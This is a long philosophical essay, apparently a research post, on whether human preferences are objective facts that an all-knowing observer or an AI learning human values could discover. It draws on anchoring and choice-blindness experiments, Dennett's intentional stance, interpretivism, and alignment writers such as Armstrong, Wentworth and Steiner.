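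The philosopher Keith Frankish similarly thinks that when people attend to their experiences, their brains misrepresent ordinary physical states as having special inner qualities. On his view, tea affects Ruth in many ways, and her brain sums up these effects as a simple "niceness" that isn't there. The illusionists' main evidence is that physical processes seem able to explain everything people say about their feelings. Cutter and Crummett accept, at least as a starting assumption, that physical processes can explain this, and infer that we are very lucky that what we say is true. An illusionist infers that we would say it whether or not it was true, so our saying it is no evidence for qualia.

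Many people cannot believe that agony only seems to have a felt quality, because seeming to be in agony is already terrible. Illusionists answer that "seeming" here means being disposed to judge and react in certain ways. This answer is consistent, but someone with toothache may reasonably feel more certain that the ache has a felt quality than of any premise in the argument that it doesn't.

If illusionists are right, Veedrac can still say that liking is an objective fact, but has to choose what "liking" means. If it means a private felt quality, nobody has ever liked anything, and the phenomenal sense of preference refers to nothing. If it means the physical states that people mistake for such a quality, the phenomenal sense becomes part of the functional one. The second meaning is more sensible, and it makes inversion impossible because no separate quality is left to invert. But the observer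 would then learn nothing new at the third step, and would still have to decide which of the brain's mechanisms for choosing, wanting and liking to call preference.

A helper might not need to settle whether qualia exist. François Kammerer argues that phenomenal consciousness probably doesn't have the special importance for value and moral status that people usually give it. Leonard Dung has defended its importance, and Kammerer has replied that the defence fails. If Kammerer is right, a helper might have to care about what Ruth seeks, avoids and endorses, even if nobody could say how drinking her tea feels to her.

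### Is pleasure a kind of symmetry?

Michael Johnson offered a more optimistic answer in *Principia Qualia* (2016). According to *a review of principia qualia*, his main concern is to identify which conscious agents feel pleasure and pain. He assumed that a complete theory of consciousness would represent every experience as a mathematical object, and proposed that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. If he is right, an observer with such a theory could calculate how pleasant Ruth finds her tea without looking at her behaviour.

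In an online discussion of the essay, Carl Shulman objected that symmetry has no close connection to what pleasure and pain normally do. An artificial agent could be programmed to smile, seek rewards, avoid injuries, protect its injured limbs and take painkillers. Shulman thought a designer could also choose whether getting what it sought made the agent's internal states more symmetrical, less symmetrical or neither. Reversing the signs of its rewards wouldn't reliably reverse their effect on symmetry. The theory might therefore imply that an agent was in bliss while it did everything it could to escape.

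Johnson accepted that valence and behaviour could in principle fail to match. But he thought evolution could hardly produce an agent that sought suffering, and that building one from scratch would be far harder than building a normal one. This resembles Veedrac's guess about a physical asymmetry between good and bad experiences. If Johnson could show that his claim is true, the observer would have a physical reason to think Ruth isn't inverted, but so far the claim is only a prediction of his theory.

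The theory also has to be tested against evidence of how experiences feel. Johnson expected people's reports of their feelings to be fairly accurate because evolution would have kept them so, though he admitted there could be large blind spots where accuracy brought no advantage. But if inversion is possible, people would give the same reports whether symmetry felt good or bad. An observer that could measure the symmetry of every experience would still have to learn, from its own feelings or someone else's, whether more symmetry felt better or worse.

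## Are people's likings settled enough to be found?

Even if the observer gets past every obstacle so far and knows exactly how tea and coffee feel to Ruth, it can't find a settled liking if she doesn't have one. If Ruth says on Monday that she likes tea more and on Tuesday that she likes coffee more, she may have liked one of them more all along and been wrong about it on one of the days. Or her liking may have changed, perhaps because she slept badly on Monday night. Or there may have been no fact about which she liked more until someone asked her, and she made up an answer.

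Different evidence would support each explanation. If Ruth is wrong about a settled liking, other signs should match each other but not what she says, including which cup she finishes, how her face moves and, for an observer at the third step, how the drinks feel to her. If her liking changes with circumstances, she should give the same answer whenever the circumstances are the same, however anyone words the question. If she makes up her answers, they should depend on details that have nothing to do with the drinks, such as which one the questioner names first, and nothing in her brain or her experience just before the question should favour either drink.

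Psychologists can test only part of this, because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. So they usually assign people at random to different versions of a question and compare the groups' answers.

### Paying for poetry, or being paid to hear it

Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay for the chance to whitewash a fence by pretending the chore is a treat. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, tried something similar with poetry. They told 146 Berkeley students that their professor, Dan Ariely, would read aloud from Walt Whitman for 15 minutes the following week. They asked half the students whether, hypothetically, they would pay $2 to listen, and the other half whether they would listen in return for $2. In the first group, 3 per cent would pay, while in the second, 59 per cent would listen for the money. Then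 the students learned the reading would be free. Of those asked about paying, 35 per cent wanted to come, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about being paid.

The students may have taken the question as a hint about quality, since people are rarely paid to do something enjoyable. Ariely and colleagues tried to remove the hint in a version with 81 students at MIT. The professor first read a minute of the poetry aloud. The students then saw both questions on the same page and answered the one assigned by the last digit of their social security number, so they could see that the choice was random. This time 49 per cent of those who had considered paying would come for free, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

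Because the questions were assigned at random, each group's answers show roughly how the whole class would have responded to its question. Whichever question they answered, at most 9 per cent would have come and at most 51 per cent would have stayed away, so for at least 40 per cent the answer depended on the question. With so few students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent, but even 20 per cent would be a large share of the class.

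An observer who knew these students' policies would know how each of them would answer either question. There could also be a further fact about whether the swayed students liked the poetry. They said whether they would come, which also depends on what else they could do with the time, and nobody measured how the sample minute felt. If the observer found that it mildly bored them whichever question they answered, they had a settled dislike and some of them misjudged what it implied. If the question itself changed how the poetry struck them, they had no settled liking beforehand for the observer to find.

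The wording may be just another circumstance, so that each student had one liking after the question about paying and another after the question about being paid. But that doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to reserve a student a seat before asking anything.

In another version of the experiment, students at MIT considered either paying $10 to hear ten minutes of poetry or accepting $10 to hear it, and then named prices for one, three and six minutes. The first group offered more for longer readings, and the second demanded more. Ariely later recalled that the offers ran from $1 to about $4, and that the students who made them could have asked for money instead but didn't. An economist who saw only one of the groups would have found orderly preferences, even though each student was only staying consistent with a starting point set by chance.

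### How well do the anchoring results hold up?

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number on a later judgment. Ariely and colleagues reported a case in 2003 that Armstrong and Mindermann later used as an example of how intricate human biases are. Business students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, said whether they would buy various goods at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $27.91 on average for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while the fifth with the lowest offered $8.64. But whatever their numbers, the students priced a finer wine above the ordinary one, so they seemed to know which bottle was worth more to them without knowing how much either was worth.

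The same thing happened with an unpleasant noise, which the students had already heard when they named their prices. They wanted about one and a half times as much money to hear it for 300 seconds as for 100, but students with low numbers wanted much less than students with high numbers at every length.

Other researchers have found much weaker anchoring effects. Using the 2003 method, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, repeated an anchoring study that had reported a 31 per cent rise in people's bids. Their design had a 96 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, up from 46 per cent, and they found a rise of 3.4 per cent, statistically indistinguishable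 from zero. Maniadis and Tufano (2013), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, also questioned some anchoring results and showed that a few independent replications can greatly help to separate real findings from flukes.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measured effects and finds a large anchoring effect overall, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, as it was in the 2003 study. Maniadis reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices that found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. The two reviews reach different conclusions about whether having real money at stake weakens anchoring.

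These corrections make the observer's task look easier, because people's valuations look more settled than they did in 2003. They don't directly test the poetry result, which is about whether people want something at all rather than how much they would pay for it, but they are a reason not to rely much on a result from 81 students.

Anchoring may also show how far a valuation is settled. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* (Lee and Morewedge, 2021) reports 11 experiments with 3,552 adults, in which anchors had more influence on judgments of larger quantities, for which a wider range of answers seems plausible. If valuations work in the same way, an anchor can change what someone who would pay between £8 and £12 for a bottle offers within that range, but not much beyond it. The observer could then report the range, but would be wrong to report any single price.

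### People who defend choices they didn't make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that you have been given something other than what you chose. In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). Three times with each person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent by the most generous count. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that when the experimenters described such a trick to these participants, most were confident they would have spotted it.

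People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face in the photo they were now holding. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might praise the other woman's dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so some trace of the original preference had survived.

Taste and smell gave similar results. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a stall in a Swedish supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams and two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so an experimenter could secretly turn it over and swap the samples. The shoppers rated both samples, picked one, and then explained their choice while trying what they thought was the same sample again. They objected at once to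 about 14 per cent of the swaps. About a third detected the change, counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed and those who remarked only that the sample now tasted or smelled different. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, no more than half detected the swap.

These shoppers may have had real preferences even though they missed the swaps. They had tried both products, rated them and picked one before anyone gave them the wrong sample, and a person can like one jam more and a minute later lose track of which it was. If the failures came from weak preferences, people who had rated the samples further apart should have noticed more swaps. They did for jam but not for tea. Shoppers who expected to take their chosen tea home noticed 20 per cent of the swaps, while those who expected nothing noticed 46 per cent, a result that is harder to explain on any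 view.

More recent work suggests that many people notice the swaps but keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the test on a computer and recorded pupil size, which increases with surprise. In an experiment with photographs, 41 people reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the experimenters explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, which brought the total share reported to 92 per cent. People's pupils also widened at swaps they did not report. Many said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

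In a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between faces, about a quarter of the swaps went unreported both times. So choice blindness didn't disappear, and people who point to a swapped pair afterwards may partly be guessing. Grassi and colleagues also used eight swaps per person, which gave people more chances to become suspicious than the original three. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so a shopper who praises the wrong jam may simply trust the experimenter.

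### Do people make up their preferences as they go?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects which preference they construct. In the 1970s, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price for the riskier one, though both tasks are supposed to show which bet a person prefers. The usual explanation is that people attend more to the odds when they choose and more to the prize when they name a price.

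In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the cognitive scientist Nick Chater comes much closer than Slovic to claiming that people construct every preference from nothing. He argues that people have no store of beliefs and desires behind their words, and compares them to characters in novels. Tolstoy's text doesn't settle what Anna Karenina felt on every occasion, and research couldn't settle it either, because there are no further facts to find. Chater thinks the brain similarly improvises an answer when it needs one and tries to fit it to earlier answers. Vogel's thesis on choice blindness also treats self-knowledge as interpretation.

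If Chater is right, the observer would find no stored ranking of drinks in Ruth's brain, but it could still find preferences. Ruth's brain determines how she would answer a new question, whereas nothing determines how Anna, who has no brain, would answer one Tolstoy never asked. If Ruth would improvise "tea" however anyone asked, she prefers tea in the behavioural sense. She may also enjoy tea more than other drinks whenever she has it. Chater's view threatens the idea that her preference exists before she improvises and that her answers merely report it. The threat is greatest where her answers would vary with how she was asked.

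People's likings are more settled when the options differ as much as Veedrac's happy life and life of pure agony. It is hard to believe that anyone would want the life of agony because they were asked whether they would pay $2 for it rather than whether they would accept it for $2. Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose a somewhat ambiguous experience and accepted that others are clearly good or bad. The students' agreement about the better wine also suggests that likings are more settled when the options clearly differ, as does the finding by Grassi and colleagues that people reported more swaps when the two faces differed more in attractiveness.

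This reply works when one option is far more appealing than the other, but not for every preference that matters a great deal. Ariely and colleagues suggest that marriage, education, jobs and emigration may be more open to arbitrary influence than a poetry reading, because each mixes many good and bad experiences that are hard to add up. They give the example of a holiday with quiet hours on the beach, delicious meals, screaming children and worries about money. Someone may spend months choosing between two careers and still have no underlying preference for either that holds however the question is worded.

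### What people don't know about their own feelings

People can also be wrong about feelings that are definite. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks we are poor judges even of our current experience. In one of his examples, his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He looks inward, finds no anger and sincerely denies it, but he thinks she is usually right because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind. Daniel Haybron, another philosopher, has argued that people may not know how happy they are, because a low, steady tension is easy to overlook, people get used to it, and they remember past moods badly.

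Choice blindness adds to these doubts because people confidently give reasons that can't have been theirs. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to continue the work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their own behaviour.

If self-reflection is unreliable, asking people is a poor way to learn their preferences. This matters much less to the observer at the third step, which doesn't have to ask. Schwitzgebel's example even assumes that there is something to find, since he could be wrong about his anger only if he was angry. The problem is more serious for Armstrong, who accepted in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that people could define their preferences through empathy and self-reflection. What they define that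 way may not match what they feel.

If an observer at the second step had to learn from people's reports which brain states are pleasant, it would inherit their mistakes. But some people who can't say whether they are enjoying a party may not be overlooking anything. They may feel some warmth, boredom and irritation at the noise. Each feeling may be definite without there being any further fact about whether they add up to enjoyment.

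### A ranking with gaps

What could the observer truthfully report about someone whose likings are only partly settled? Suppose Ruth has a free quarter of an hour one Saturday morning, before her doctor has said anything about coffee. She could spend it with tea, with coffee, at a poetry reading or with a toothache. The observer knows what each would be worth to her after a question about paying and after a question about being paid. In these invented figures, a minus sign means that she would want that much money to put up with it:

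| Option | After a question about paying | After a question about being paid |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | £3.00 | £1.00 |
| Coffee | £2.00 | £0.50 |
| Poetry reading | £2.50 | −£1.00 |
| Toothache | −£40.00 | −£90.00 |

Four options make six pairs, and Ruth ranks five of them the same way in both columns. She puts tea above coffee and the reading, and all three above the toothache. Only the order of coffee and the reading differs. The observer should therefore report that tea comes first and the toothache last, with coffee and the reading in between and unranked against each other.

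A gap is different from a tie. If coffee and the reading were tied, any small improvement to the coffee would put it ahead. But adding a biscuit worth 30p raises the coffee to £2.30 in one column and 80p in the other, so it still loses to the reading after one question and beats it after the other. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this kind of test to show that two things can fail to be comparable in value.

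The strength of Ruth's preferences is less settled than their direction. She values tea above the reading by 50p in one column and by £2 in the other. Her preference for tea over coffee is stronger than her preference for tea over the reading after the question about paying, but weaker after the question about being paid.

Decision theorists often measure the strength of a preference with lotteries. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that a ranking of lotteries can arguably show the relative sizes of differences in a person's well-being, though other philosophers and economists dispute this use. For example, we could ask what risk of a toothache Ruth would accept to have tea instead of coffee. If the sums in the table measure how good the options are for her, she would accept a risk of up to 1 in 43 after the first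 question and 1 in 182 after the second. So lotteries determine the strength of a preference only if people's rankings of lotteries are settled, and Slovic and Lichtenstein found their reversals with such gambles.

The report should also specify which circumstances it covers. Coffee would keep Ruth awake in the evening, so suppose she would then rank it below the reading after either question. She would have a complete ranking of the four options for evenings, though not for Saturday mornings. Her liking changes with circumstances, but it is just as real as one that stays the same.

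The number of gaps the observer reports depends on which questions it counts. If it counted only questions about paying, it would report none. If it also counted questions put to Ruth when she was drunk or half asleep, tea and coffee might become unranked too. The toothache would rank last for almost any set of questions.

Cycles, like gaps, can keep a set of preferences from forming a ranking. Greaves and Lederman think it at least seems possible to prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. The observer could report those three comparisons but couldn't put the desserts in order. Armstrong's research programme starts from comparisons like these. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, it deals mostly with "partial preferences", which rank one thing above another in a particular context, and only then tries to combine them.

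Veedrac's comparison with temperature suits the toothache better than it suits the coffee and the reading. Temperature puts all objects in order, because when any two touch, either heat flows from one to the other or they are equally hot. Nothing guarantees that likings can be fully ordered in the same way. Veedrac needed only an objective sense in which people like some things more than others, and Ruth's preference for tea over a toothache provides one if anything does. Armstrong denied that an outsider would find a specific set of preferences. If "specific" means that the ranking covers every pair of options, Armstrong is right about Ruth on Saturday mornings, but only because she has no complete ranking to find.

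## Is a preference that depends on an interpreter any less a fact?

Armstrong would say that Ruth ranks even the toothache below tea only under an interpretation. Even if he is right, preferences might be hardly less factual for depending on interpreters. A banknote is worth £10 only because people treat it as worth £10, but a tourist who thinks it is worth £50 is mistaken. Daniel Dennett, from whom Armstrong took the word "stance", thought that beliefs and desires were perfectly objective, although nobody could identify them without adopting a stance.

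### Dennett's Martians

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, which lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without having to open it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and anyone who attributes a more unusual desire must explain how it arose. Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail.

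This may seem to let us attribute beliefs and desires to almost anything. Dennett pointed out that the lectern in his lecture room could be said to believe that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but we already knew it would and chose its desires to fit. The obedient description of Sam, on which he wants only to do whatever he does, has the same defect, because nobody can use it to predict what Sam will do without already knowing.

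The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder problem. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they can predict people from physics alone, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They know days in advance which ink marks will appear on a stock ticker tape, and they never treat anyone as wanting anything. If being an agent depends on how useful it is to treat you as one, people seem not to be agents from the Martians' point of view.

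Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern in the world, however good their predictions were. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares in General Motors. They would still not see that countless other movements, or a call from a different broker, would have affected the market in the same way.

He also imagined a contest in which a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Someone she calls "dear" is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating a great many things, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash.

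The observer in our thought experiment is better placed than these Martians. It knows what would happen in every situation, so it knows that other finger movements would have bought the shares too. It has all the information in the pattern, and the only doubt is whether it would group that information as we do. Dennett thought that the Martians might fail to see us as agents but could not lack the concept of an agent, because anyone who observes, theorises and communicates must see themselves as having beliefs and desires. If he was right, the observer already has some idea of wanting, though perhaps not the same one as ours.

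### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave a test for whether a pattern is real. He printed pictures made of ten rows of 90 dots. In each row, ten black dots alternated with ten white ones, producing five black bars, and he then changed some of the dots at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the wrong dots takes far fewer bits if only a few dots are wrong, but saves nothing if the list gets too long. On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

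Ruth's preference for tea easily passes this test. The description "She wants tea and thinks it is in the blue pot" covers many different arm movements, shopping lists and complaints to hotels. The pattern would exist even if no human had noticed it, so Dennett agrees with Veedrac to this extent.

But several patterns can pass the test at once. Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a woman, Ella, will do. Each has a theory of her beliefs and desires, expects some errors, and is right about some things the other gets wrong. Their disagreements may be as grave as whether Ella will take her own life or as slight as whether she will order steak or lobster. Dennett thought that if both win money in the long run, and neither can find a way to learn from the other's successes, there might be no deeper fact about which theory describes what Ella really believes and wants.

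Dennett disagreed here with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who, long before Veedrac, had compared two equally good interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett called the analogy flawed because Brown and Jones disagree about Ella, whereas switching between temperature scales never changes the prediction of whether a kettle will boil.

The rival descriptions of Sam are a different case, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Dennett considered a similar case in a footnote, in which two people predict exactly the same behaviour from a machine but think it is running different programs, and so disagree about which of its actions are errors. He wrote that the question of which program it is really running "has no answer". Armstrong says almost the same about people.

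Dennett doubted that radically different interpretations would be much of a problem for humans in practice. He compared interpreting someone to breaking a code. A short coded message may have several solutions, but a long one is very unlikely to have two that both make sense, and a human life is like a very long message. That argument works against most rival interpretations, but not against the one that reverses every preference. Suppose we say that Sam hates everything he pursues and always chooses perversely. That description fits a long record of his behaviour as well as a short one. Dennett's stance excludes it, but only because the first step is to assume that Sam is rational.

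### Predicting people and pleasing them

Dennett adopted his stance to predict people, while Armstrong adopted his to find out what would satisfy them. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong accepted that the two are closely related, because anyone who predicts people well has to allow for their occasional irrationality.

But a description that is good enough for predicting what someone will do may not be enough for deciding what to do for him. If a man reads gossip on his phone until one in the morning, we could say that he wants gossip more than sleep, and grumbles about being tired because people generally do. Or we could say that he wants to sleep but can't resist headlines. Given enough detail, both descriptions predict the same late nights and the same grumbling, so either would do for betting on his bedtime. But someone building him a phone has to choose between them,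 and Dennett's test doesn't help, because both patterns are real.

Armstrong suggested an explanation for why people rarely notice this difficulty. Humans, he proposed, have evolved something like an empathy module, which takes in another person's behaviour and returns a judgement about what they want. A second module uses that judgement to predict what they will do next. It was probably easier for one module to evolve on top of the other than for both to evolve from scratch. Understanding someone's goals therefore makes us better at predicting them, which makes it feel as if the goals were there to be found, but Armstrong takes this success as evidence about our own minds.

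Veedrac also answered this, using Armstrong's example of the angry god behind the thunder. Thor is a complicated hypothesis until you see him in the sky throwing lightning. After that, he is the only reasonable explanation, because a brain that gets angry requires far fewer assumptions than that much coincidence. The observer doesn't have to hypothesize human brains, since it can look inside them, and it will find that Ruth's brain works much like the brains of the people who interpret her.

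This is a good reply to the suggestion that empathy is only a projection. If Ruth's friends judge her by imagining themselves in her place, and are built like her, their judgements carry information about her. But the reply doesn't answer Armstrong's main point. The friends also share her weaknesses, and an accurate simulation of someone who can't put down his phone wouldn't be able to put it down either. The friends have to make a further judgement to call that a weakness.

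### Who is the interpreter?

If facts about preference depend on interpretation, we should be able to say whose interpretation they depend on. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne examined the most direct answer, which he found in Dennett and Davidson. They held that someone has a belief if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would say so, on his reading. Byrne wrote mostly about belief, but his objections apply to preferences too.

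One objection is that an interpreter's presence could change what a person believes. Someone might firmly believe that nobody is watching them, and lose that belief as soon as an interpreter turned up. In another of Byrne's cases, you are walking alone and glimpse a rabbit in the long grass. You give no sign of having seen it and soon forget it. For a moment you believed there was a rabbit ahead, but an interpreter who watched everything you did would have no reason to say so. A passing wish for cake could go unnoticed in the same way.

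To detect the rabbit belief, the interpreter would have to know what you would have done in other circumstances, such as if a hunter had asked you about rabbits. Our observer knows this, and we can stipulate that it watches without disturbing anyone. But Byrne's point was that no ordinary person has such knowledge. The more knowledge we give the interpreter, the less reason we have to see its judgments as improved versions of our own.

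*Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* (Curry 2021) keeps interpretivism but drops the claim that makes it vulnerable. On this account, to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it, whether or not any interpreter could find this out. Curry's *How Beliefs are like Colors* (2021) compares the beliefs we attribute to one another with colours, on the view held by some philosophers that colours are relations between objects and those who see them. On that view, a ripe tomato is red in relation to human eyes even when it is in a locked cupboard where no one can see it.

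Byrne also observed, more awkwardly for Armstrong, that interpreters have beliefs themselves, so a theory that explains belief by what interpreters would believe can't tell us what belief consists in. Armstrong says that people adopt a stance for a purpose, and to have a purpose is to want something. If all wanting depends on a stance, so does the wanting that leads someone to adopt one. This circle may be harmless, as it is with money, which each of us accepts because others will. But it makes it hard to believe that wanting exists only in an interpreter's judgment, since there would have to be an interpreter first.

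### Preferred by human standards

A middle position between Armstrong and Veedrac is that a preference could depend on a standard of interpretation and still be a fact that any observer might learn. Whether something is poisonous depends on the creature. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but, in ordinary amounts, not to humans, and an alien chemist with no stomach could still learn what it does to dogs. In the same way, an observer that would never have thought of interpreting Ruth by human standards might still learn that, by those standards, she prefers tea.

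The comparison isn't perfect, because chocolate would poison dogs whatever anyone thought, whereas the human standard consists of how people judge. "Fashionable in 1965" is a closer comparison, since it depends entirely on what people thought, yet historians can be right or wrong about it. Byrne explained why this dependence need not make every opinion equally good. If we define what is morally good by the verdict of an impartial human observer, a person who disagrees with that observer is mistaken. We can also tie the definition to human beings as they actually are, so that the facts would have been the same even if people had come to judge differently.

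An observer at the first step could already learn a great deal about preferences by human standards. It knows every person's policy, including what each would say after seeing any amount of evidence about Ruth. It could therefore work out how her friends would judge her preferences if they had a film of every choice she would ever make, or after they had heard one another's arguments. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the extra information comes from a decision to treat human judgements about Ruth as the standard.

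Armstrong has said much the same, accepting that we can infer people's preferences from their behaviour if we assume that the empathy module interprets them correctly. He thought his remaining disagreement with those who found this assumption obviously true was mostly one of emphasis. They thought we accept it because it is true, while he thought we choose to accept it because it agrees with our intuitions.

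But the emphasis affects the answer to Veedrac's question, which was about preferences in the everyday sense. Armstrong wrote that a machine that called humans fully rational "would not be wrong". If the machine uses "rational" as English speakers do, and the human standard is part of that meaning, it would be wrong, just as it would be wrong to call chocolate harmless to dogs. It would be right only if it used the word for something else, such as a division of behaviour that simplifies its predictions.

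Human standards also differ. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people attribute beliefs by many norms, so an interpretivist must either deny that norms determine what people believe or accept that different norms do so in different contexts. People surely attribute preferences by many norms too. A parent, a doctor and a shopkeeper may all know the man with the phone well and disagree about whether he wants to stay up. Dennett accepted that two cultures might credit the same person with different beliefs and desires, and added that when there is no single right answer, this too is an objective fact. So the observer could report which of Ruth's preferences hold by every standard people use and which hold only by some.

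### Knowing a standard and living by it

Someone who isn't Jewish can learn which foods are kosher and correctly sort everything in a supermarket without keeping kosher. Learning a concept doesn't commit anyone to being guided by it. An observer could therefore know exactly what people prefer by human standards and have no inclination to give it to them.

Armstrong's remark that the human empathy module has to go into the machine conflates knowing what people want with having a reason to act on it. A machine that can predict what every person would say about Ruth's wants can already divide her behaviour into wants and mistakes as humans do. It may still lack a reason to act on that division rather than another, just as a burglar can know that you want to keep your television and take it anyway. That is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't make the preferences any less real.

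A different problem arises if the machine has to learn the human standard from a limited number of examples. Armstrong expected a clickbait filter trained on programmers' labels to do badly in unfamiliar situations. He thought *Star Trek* is more familiar to us than seventh-century China, because its aliens are modern people with one or two traits exaggerated, while people in seventh-century China thought about society and good behaviour in ways we would find very foreign. Our observer doesn't have to extrapolate, because it knows what people would say in every case. But in the strangest cases, people may have no settled judgement for it to know.

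### Machines that predict human choices

Researchers have begun to build modest versions of an observer at the first step. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues, describes Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option.

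Critics doubt that Centaur works as a human mind does. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat strings of 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one particular answer, and Centaur often still gave the answers that people had given to the original task. It seems to have learned patterns in the answers that don't depend on understanding the task.

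Fixing these faults would make little difference to our question. A perfect Centaur would predict that most of the students in the cold-water experiment would repeat the longer trial. But we couldn't tell from that prediction whether they preferred more pain or misremembered it, because the data record what people chose without marking which choices were mistakes.

Language models also learn from what people write, which often includes remarks about wants and mistakes, such as that they wish they had gone to bed earlier or that a friend is only pretending to like her job. A system that can predict such remarks has learned something about the human standard that no record of button presses contains. A machine can therefore learn our shared assumptions from examples, as it learns grammar. But it learns them as facts about what people say, and some of what people say about one another is unkind,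 out of date or false, so someone still has to decide which of these judgements set the standard.

### Would any intelligent observer find human values?

So far we have assumed that the observer might need humans to teach it the concept of a preference. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* asks whether human values might be a natural abstraction, a concept that a wide range of learners would arrive at by themselves. Such an abstraction summarises the information about a thing that matters far away from it. For example, to predict how a hot bath will warm a room, you need the temperature of the water, not the position of every molecule, so any learner with limited memory has a reason to discover temperature. If people's values are like that, such learners would discover them too, because what people want affects so much of what happens around them.

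This would support Veedrac's view, but the argument applies least to the observer we have been imagining. Wentworth pointed out that a model that tracks everything at the level of basic physics doesn't need abstractions, because it keeps all the information. A less powerful mind would have to notice that people want things. The observer, like Dennett's Martians, can calculate every particle and so could do without the idea, though nothing stops it from noticing.

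Wentworth later explained that he had meant something more limited. He was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about human values themselves. Ruth's tea may therefore be a natural thing to have a concept of even if her preference for it isn't. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he also considered what would follow if natural abstraction failed completely. The translation of a human concept into a machine's own terms might then be too long to fit inside the machine. Our observer has room for a translation of any length, so it could still represent the concept, even if the concept was unnatural for it.

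Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of essays on how machines might learn human values, denies that people have "True Values" to be found. He argues that nobody can infer values from a collection of atoms without first deciding which atoms belong to the person, how to draw conclusions from them, and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Different decisions give different values, and no set is privileged. Steiner grants in *Goodhart* that assuming True Values works well where people are simply wrong about what a policy will lead to. For example, if a school drills pupils for a test and they learn nothing else, we hardly need a theory of values to see that nobody wanted this.

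One of his readers objected that he had shown only that values are hard to infer, not that there are none. But if several equally good ways of inferring them give different results, more skill at inference won't help. Wentworth had a better reply to arguments like Steiner's. Suppose an engineer programs a goal into a robot. Someone who studies the robot's atoms won't find a goal, and someone who studies its circuits may describe it as pursuing a different one. But "the goal I programmed into the robot" still refers to one definite thing, because the engineer's concept specifies the level at which to look. A reader of Armstrong's made a similar point about computer files. A physicist who simulates every transistor doesn't need the concept of a file, and could devise endless rival ways of dividing the disk into files, yet nobody concludes that computers have no files.

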